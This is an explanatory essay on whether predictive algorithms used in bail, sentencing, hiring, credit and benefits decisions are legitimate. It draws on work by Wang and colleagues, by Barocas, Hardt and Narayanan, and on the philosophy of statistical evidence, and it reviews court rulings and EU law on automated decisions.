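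If no council or official takes responsibility for the system, the farmer has nobody to hold to account. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls automated rule without reasons, identifiable authors or any real chance of reconsideration "governance by no one". It mainly discusses whether the public will accept such rule as legitimate, rather than whether the rule is morally justified, but the farmer has a moral complaint as well. When her field is flooded, she needs someone who can explain why, pay for the damage and change the policy if it was wrong.

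## Acting on predictions about individual people

Suppose a court has a model that predicts missed court dates as well as the town's forecaster predicts high water. Of every 100 defendants awaiting trial, 20 would miss their court date if released. The model flags 25 of the 100, and 17 of those would miss it. If the judge jails everyone the model flags, 68% of those jailed would have missed their court date and 32% would have appeared.

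Unlike a false alarm about the river, which costs money, a false alarm about a defendant jails someone who would have come to court. The eight defendants in this position cannot prove from jail that they would have come. The model still supplies 0.314 bits of information, but the judge cannot use that figure to determine what the court owes these eight people.

A more accurate model would make the group smaller but wouldn't settle the question. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If one wrongful conviction is exactly as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, a court should convict whenever the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. A court that convicted people who each had a 95% chance of being guilty would still be wrong about five in every hundred, and each of those five could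 ask why the court had treated them like the other 95.

### The case against predictive optimization

Predictive optimization means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then deciding how to treat that person based on the prediction. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) explains the definition with college admissions. A college that predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions meets the definition. The definition excludes admitting everyone above a fixed test score, which uses no machine learning, and training a model to imitate admissions officers, which doesn't predict a future event. It also excludes ranking whole high schools by how well their pupils will do, because that isn't a decision about individuals.

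Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples, and chose eight with especially serious consequences. One is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Another helps Allegheny County in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. Others help companies choose whom to hire, lend to or insure. Developers commonly claim their systems are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that seven recurring flaws undermine these claims, so people should presume any such system is illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

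| Flaw | Example | Could a better model repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to leave school because he is moving to another city, so tutoring won't keep him | Only with evidence of what the help achieves |
| The model predicts a substitute for what matters | Records show arrests, not crimes | Sometimes, if somebody can measure a better target |
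| The people in the data differ from the people judged | Some courts use a risk tool where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its data | Often, with local data |
| Individual lives are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 | Only up to a limit |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS gave more false alarms for Black defendants than for White ones | Not fully, unless its predictions are perfect |
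| People can't effectively challenge the result | The Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | No, because that takes explanations and appeals |
| People adapt to the score | A defendant can guess the best answer when asked if a hungry person has a right to steal | Partly, by using information that is hard to fake |

Wang and colleagues' claim that technical fixes can't remove any of these flaws is too strong for some of them. Optum sold a model that helped health-care organisations choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted medical costs, as Wang and colleagues note on their project page. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that this put Black patients at a disadvantage, because they tended to receive less care than equally sick White patients and so cost less. When the researchers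 changed the target to a mixture of health and costs, the bias fell by 84%.

Even so, changing the target depended on someone wanting a different one. The health-care organisations may have been trying to cut costs. If so, the model served that goal, and the proper objection is to the goal itself.

The unequal errors are harder to repair. Suppose the court serves two districts. In one, 20% of defendants would miss their court date, and in the other 40% would, perhaps because fewer people there have cars. In both districts, 68% of the people the model flags would miss court, and so would 4% of the rest. For those rates to hold, the model has to flag 25% of defendants in the first district and 56% in the second. It therefore flags 10% of the defendants who would have come to court in the first district and 30% in the second. Reliable people in the second district are three times as likely to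 go to jail by mistake, although the model is perfectly calibrated in both.

Researchers proved in 2016 that this conflict is general. If two groups have different base rates and the predictions are imperfect, a calibrated score can't give both groups the same rate of false alarms and the same rate of misses. More accurate predictions can narrow the gap, but the court may do better to change how it uses them. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that defendants miss fewer court dates when they are reminded of them. A needless reminder does very little harm, so it matters much less who gets one.

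The evidence for the seven flaws is also less uniform than the thesis suggests. In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues rate the evidence as concrete for 22 of the 56 combinations of flaw and system, and as partial or circumstantial for the other 34, including all seven for a life-insurance model called Velogica. They blame the gaps largely on companies that publish little and on a shortage of research. That is a good reason to make developers supply the evidence, since nobody else can, but a company's secrecy isn't evidence that its model has a particular flaw. In the abstract of the journal version (2024), Wang and colleagues replaced the claim that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate" with the claim that it fails on its own terms.

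Wang and colleagues wrote a rubric of 27 questions, two to five for each flaw, to help people demand this evidence. Activists can use it to challenge a proposed system, and developers can use it to check their own. Wang and colleagues want stricter standards when the consequences are severe, when people can't go elsewhere, and when the decision imposes a burden such as detention instead of offering an opportunity. They see little wrong with a travel agency that predicts who may want a holiday and sends them advertisements.

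Passing the rubric wouldn't prove that anyone has the right to use the system. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) separates legitimacy, which concerns whether a system should have power over people, from fairness, which concerns how it should exercise that power. It argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with political philosophy. Wang and colleagues say they adopt no particular theory of legitimacy, and claim only that a legitimate system must be at least as accurate, fair and efficient as the public has been led to believe.

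### Arbitrary decisions and the duty to give reasons

People often object to a decision because it seems arbitrary. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) uses Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between two meanings of the word. A decision can be arbitrary because it is inconsistent, as when two identical applicants get different answers from different clerks. It can also be arbitrary because it has no good basis, even if it is consistent, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers.

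Any software that applies a fixed rule makes decisions more consistent. Predictive optimization also seems to help prevent decisions made for bad reasons, because the model uses a fact about someone only if it helps predict the outcome. This is an advantage over some traditional rules. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang found that American housing authorities gave veterans priority over households struggling with especially high rents, and rarely explained why. An authority that trains a model has to state what it is trying to predict, and people can then argue about whether that is the right aim.

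But a fact can predict an outcome and still be a poor reason for a decision. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine that the only supplier of sneakers makes small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and that runners with bigger feet are faster. Sneaker colour then predicts speed because both depend on foot size. A coach who picks runners by sneaker colour will get good results until the supplier changes the colours, but a fast runner with small feet can fairly complain that the coach could have timed her.

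People want more from a rule than accuracy. Wang and colleagues imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model's forecast of each applicant's risk of an accident. An age limit is a crude forecast, since many 15-year-olds would drive more safely than many adults. But everyone knows the limit in advance and can plan around it. Under the new system, families don't know when their children will be allowed to drive, and teenagers who are refused a license don't know why.

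Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that institutions, not lone individuals, have usually made decisions about jobs, loans and benefits, and that those institutions have procedures for giving reasons and hearing appeals. They therefore reject the common defence of opaque models that human minds are opaque too. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg argues that institutions require people to give reasons precisely because human decision-makers are inscrutable and make mistakes. An institution that replaces its staff with a model may remove this safeguard.

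The loss can have practical consequences. One American system for allocating home care asked whether a person had any foot problems, and an assessor answered no for an amputee. Anyone reviewing the case could have seen at once that this was absurd, but the form had no place for the missing information.

Even a clear explanation may not be an acceptable reason. A defendant who hears that he is going to jail because 40% of people in his district miss court understands the decision, but he didn't cause the other absences and can't change them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss US states that limit how far car insurers can consider events such as the death of a spouse or child. Such events may predict claims, because they can leave people short of money, but many people think it is wrong to charge someone more because of a bereavement.

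They also think people should be able to improve their chances by changing their behavior. This can conflict with accuracy, because the facts that people can most easily change are often the easiest to fake.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan do not claim that all automated decisions are illegitimate. Banks use models to detect stolen credit cards, and a customer whose card stops working usually suffers only a brief inconvenience. The bank bears most of the cost of its mistakes, so it has good reason to avoid them.

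### The gatecrasher

Philosophers of law ask whether statistics alone can ever justify holding someone responsible. In one example, a thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten of them bought tickets. The police stop one of them, John, as he leaves. They know nothing else about him, so the chance that he got in without paying is 99%. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, observe that convicting John on this evidence seems wrong, though convicting him on an equally reliable video would seem fine. According to Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, courts often treat statistical evidence as inadmissible even when it makes guilt just as probable as other evidence would.

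Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that statistical evidence is not enough to hold someone liable because it lacks a causal connection to the particular case. In her example, a taxi forces a woman off the road at night and injures her. Six in ten cabs in town belong to Red Cab, so Red Cab is probably responsible, but most people are reluctant to make it pay for that reason alone. If a witness thought the cab looked red, the cab's color would explain what he saw. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain the accident. The company's share of the town's cabs has neither kind of connection with this accident.

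Thomson accepts some statistical evidence about individuals. Suppose a rejected job applicant shows that the racial mix of a firm's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population. Thomson counts these figures as evidence about the applicant's case because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection.

Her test doesn't rule out forecasts. If a defendant has bought a one-way ticket abroad, his plan to flee would explain both the ticket and his absence from court. But a causal connection isn't enough to make a decision fair. If another defendant is likely to miss court because no bus runs from his district, jailing him for it would still be unjust when the court could send a car.

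Thomson admits it is hard to say why causal evidence should matter so much when it needn't make guilt any more probable. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, her answer is that such evidence provides a kind of guarantee that a correct verdict isn't correct just by luck.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher explain the difference through *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if you probably would not have held it had it been false. Suppose your lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Before you hear the result, you can be almost certain that you have lost, but you don't know it, because you would believe the same thing if you had won. If you read the winning numbers in a newspaper, you can know that you have lost, even if the chance of a misprint is also one in a million.

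John's conviction would fail this test. If he had bought a ticket, the proportion of gatecrashers would have been practically the same and the court would still have convicted him. We can see the difference by convicting everyone on the same kind of evidence:

| Evidence | People convicted | Convictions that are correct | Ticket-holders convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of the 1,000 people bought tickets | 1,000 | 99% | 10 of 10 |
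| 500 bought tickets, and a video is right about 99% of people | 500 | 99% | 5 of 500 |

Buying a ticket gives people no protection from conviction in the first case and almost complete protection in the second. A court that looks only at how many of its convictions are correct will miss this difference.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher nevertheless deny that courts should value knowledge for its own sake. They ask which of two legal systems you would choose for your children. One convicts people only when the court knows they are guilty. The other relies on evidence that can't support knowledge but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* returns to the same worry. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) also reply to Michael Pardo, who thinks a different property, safety, should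 matter in law. A belief is safe, roughly, if it could not easily have been false.

Their own reason for distrusting statistical evidence is a practical one that they adapt from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. If John knows that the court will convict everyone in the stadium, whether or not they bought a ticket, the law gives him no reason to buy one.

The same argument applies to some risk scores. If a score depends only on a defendant's age and district, deciding to come to court does nothing to keep him out of jail. A score that counts the court dates he has missed does give him a reason to attend, at least until his record is bad. The argument is much weaker when the score is used to help people. A hospital that checks on patients with a high risk of dying doesn't give anybody a reason to fall ill. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher accept that some decisions about allocating resources may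 raise no such suspicion.

A simpler version of the objection is that John has a right to be treated as an individual. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that a decision-maker can use statistics about groups and still treat people as individuals. Even a judge who believes an eyewitness relies on a generalisation about how often eyewitnesses are right. Lippert-Rasmussen also argued that a decision-maker can fail to treat people as individuals without using any statistics. An employer who throws away an application unread does this.

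Frederick Schauer made a similar point about car insurance. A careful driver with a red sports car may resent paying more because other people crash theirs. If she installs a device that records her driving, the insurer can offer her a better price, but only by comparing her with a more suitable group, people who drive as she does.

On this view, the insurer owes it to her to consider the relevant information it can reasonably get. Schauer and Lippert-Rasmussen both allow decision-makers to stop looking when more information would cost more than it is worth. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan ask whose costs should count. Collecting facts about every applicant may be expensive for a company, but the applicants already have those facts and would gladly supply them. A company that gives them no way to do so can't use the cost of collecting the facts as a defense.

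### What refusing the better predictor costs

People who reject statistical predictions usually still make predictions of their own. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant has to predict what the defendant will do, and doctors and employers make similar judgments. A court that rejects a statistical forecast may therefore be replacing a forecast with a known error rate with one whose error rate nobody has measured.

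In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' judgement with simple statistical rules. The rules did about as well or better in all but one. William Grove and colleagues (2000) examined 136 such studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the professionals did substantially better in 6% to 16%. More experienced professionals did not close the gap, and professionals did relatively worse when they had information from interviews.

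Suppose that without the model, the judge would also jail 25 of the hundred defendants. Ten of them would have missed court, twice as many as if the judge had chosen at random. But compared with a court that followed the model, the judge would jail seven more people who would have come to court and release seven more who would not. The court could use the model to prevent ten missed dates by jailing about 15 people instead of 25. The simulation of bail decisions in New York suggested that such gains might be large.

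The people the judge jails needlessly have as strong a complaint as those the model jails needlessly, and there are more of them. They are easy to overlook because no score records the mistake. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's question about the two legal systems favours the model here, since most parents would want their child to face whichever method jails fewer innocent people.

This is a powerful argument for preferring one predictor to another when somebody has to predict, but a much weaker one for using secret or complicated models. Most of the rules that beat professionals were simple enough to work out on paper. Wang and colleagues cite research in which well-designed formulas of this kind were about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. A court could publish a short table of points, let defendants check their own scores, and probably keep most of the gain in accuracy.

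Some modern systems predict no better than people. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that volunteers with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. After each case, the volunteers were told whether they had been right, but judges usually don't get this feedback. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues reported in 2020 that algorithms did better than people when the people got no such feedback.

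Meehl also recognised that a person sometimes has relevant information that the formula leaves out. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But people tend to see such exceptions where there are none, and most of the judges who overrode the bail algorithm described earlier did worse than it would have done. A court can allow exceptions and still limit judges' discretion. It can let defendants present facts that the score leaves out, require judges to record why they depart from it, and later check whether the departures led to better outcomes.

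The studies that Meehl and Grove reviewed tested only the accuracy of predictions, not whether anyone should act on them. More than a hundred American civil rights groups have called for deeper reforms of criminal justice, such as ending pre-trial detention. If they are right, courts shouldn't detain people before trial, however accurate the judge's or the model's predictions are.

### Where the law draws the line

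In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge referred to his high-risk COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the scores because the developer kept its method secret, and that a sentence that relied on data about groups wasn't individualized.

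The court upheld the sentence. It said that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the score can't be the determining factor. It also required reports containing the scores to warn judges that the method is a trade secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders, and that some studies have raised concerns about how COMPAS treats minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

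These limits depend heavily on judges' accounts of their own reasoning. A judge who has seen a high score can sincerely give other reasons for a long sentence without knowing how much the score influenced the decision. The warnings also advise caution but include no method of correction.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected this argument, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the agency could deny having made any decision, and the bank could say it didn't know how the score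 worked.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, and a company that wants to protect a trade secret must let a court or regulator weigh that interest against hers. This is close to the duty to give reasons that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan defend.

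The EU has gone further on crime. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit an offence based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. This distinction fits Thomson's view, since such facts usually have a causal connection with the crime. The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably, because a police force that combines profiling with other evidence may fall outside it.

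Such a system would normally still count as high-risk under the Act, as would many systems for hiring, credit scoring and allocating public benefits. Their developers and users will have duties concerning data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until December 2027, Europeans who are refused a job or a loan because of a model's prediction will have to rely mainly on data-protection and anti-discrimination law.
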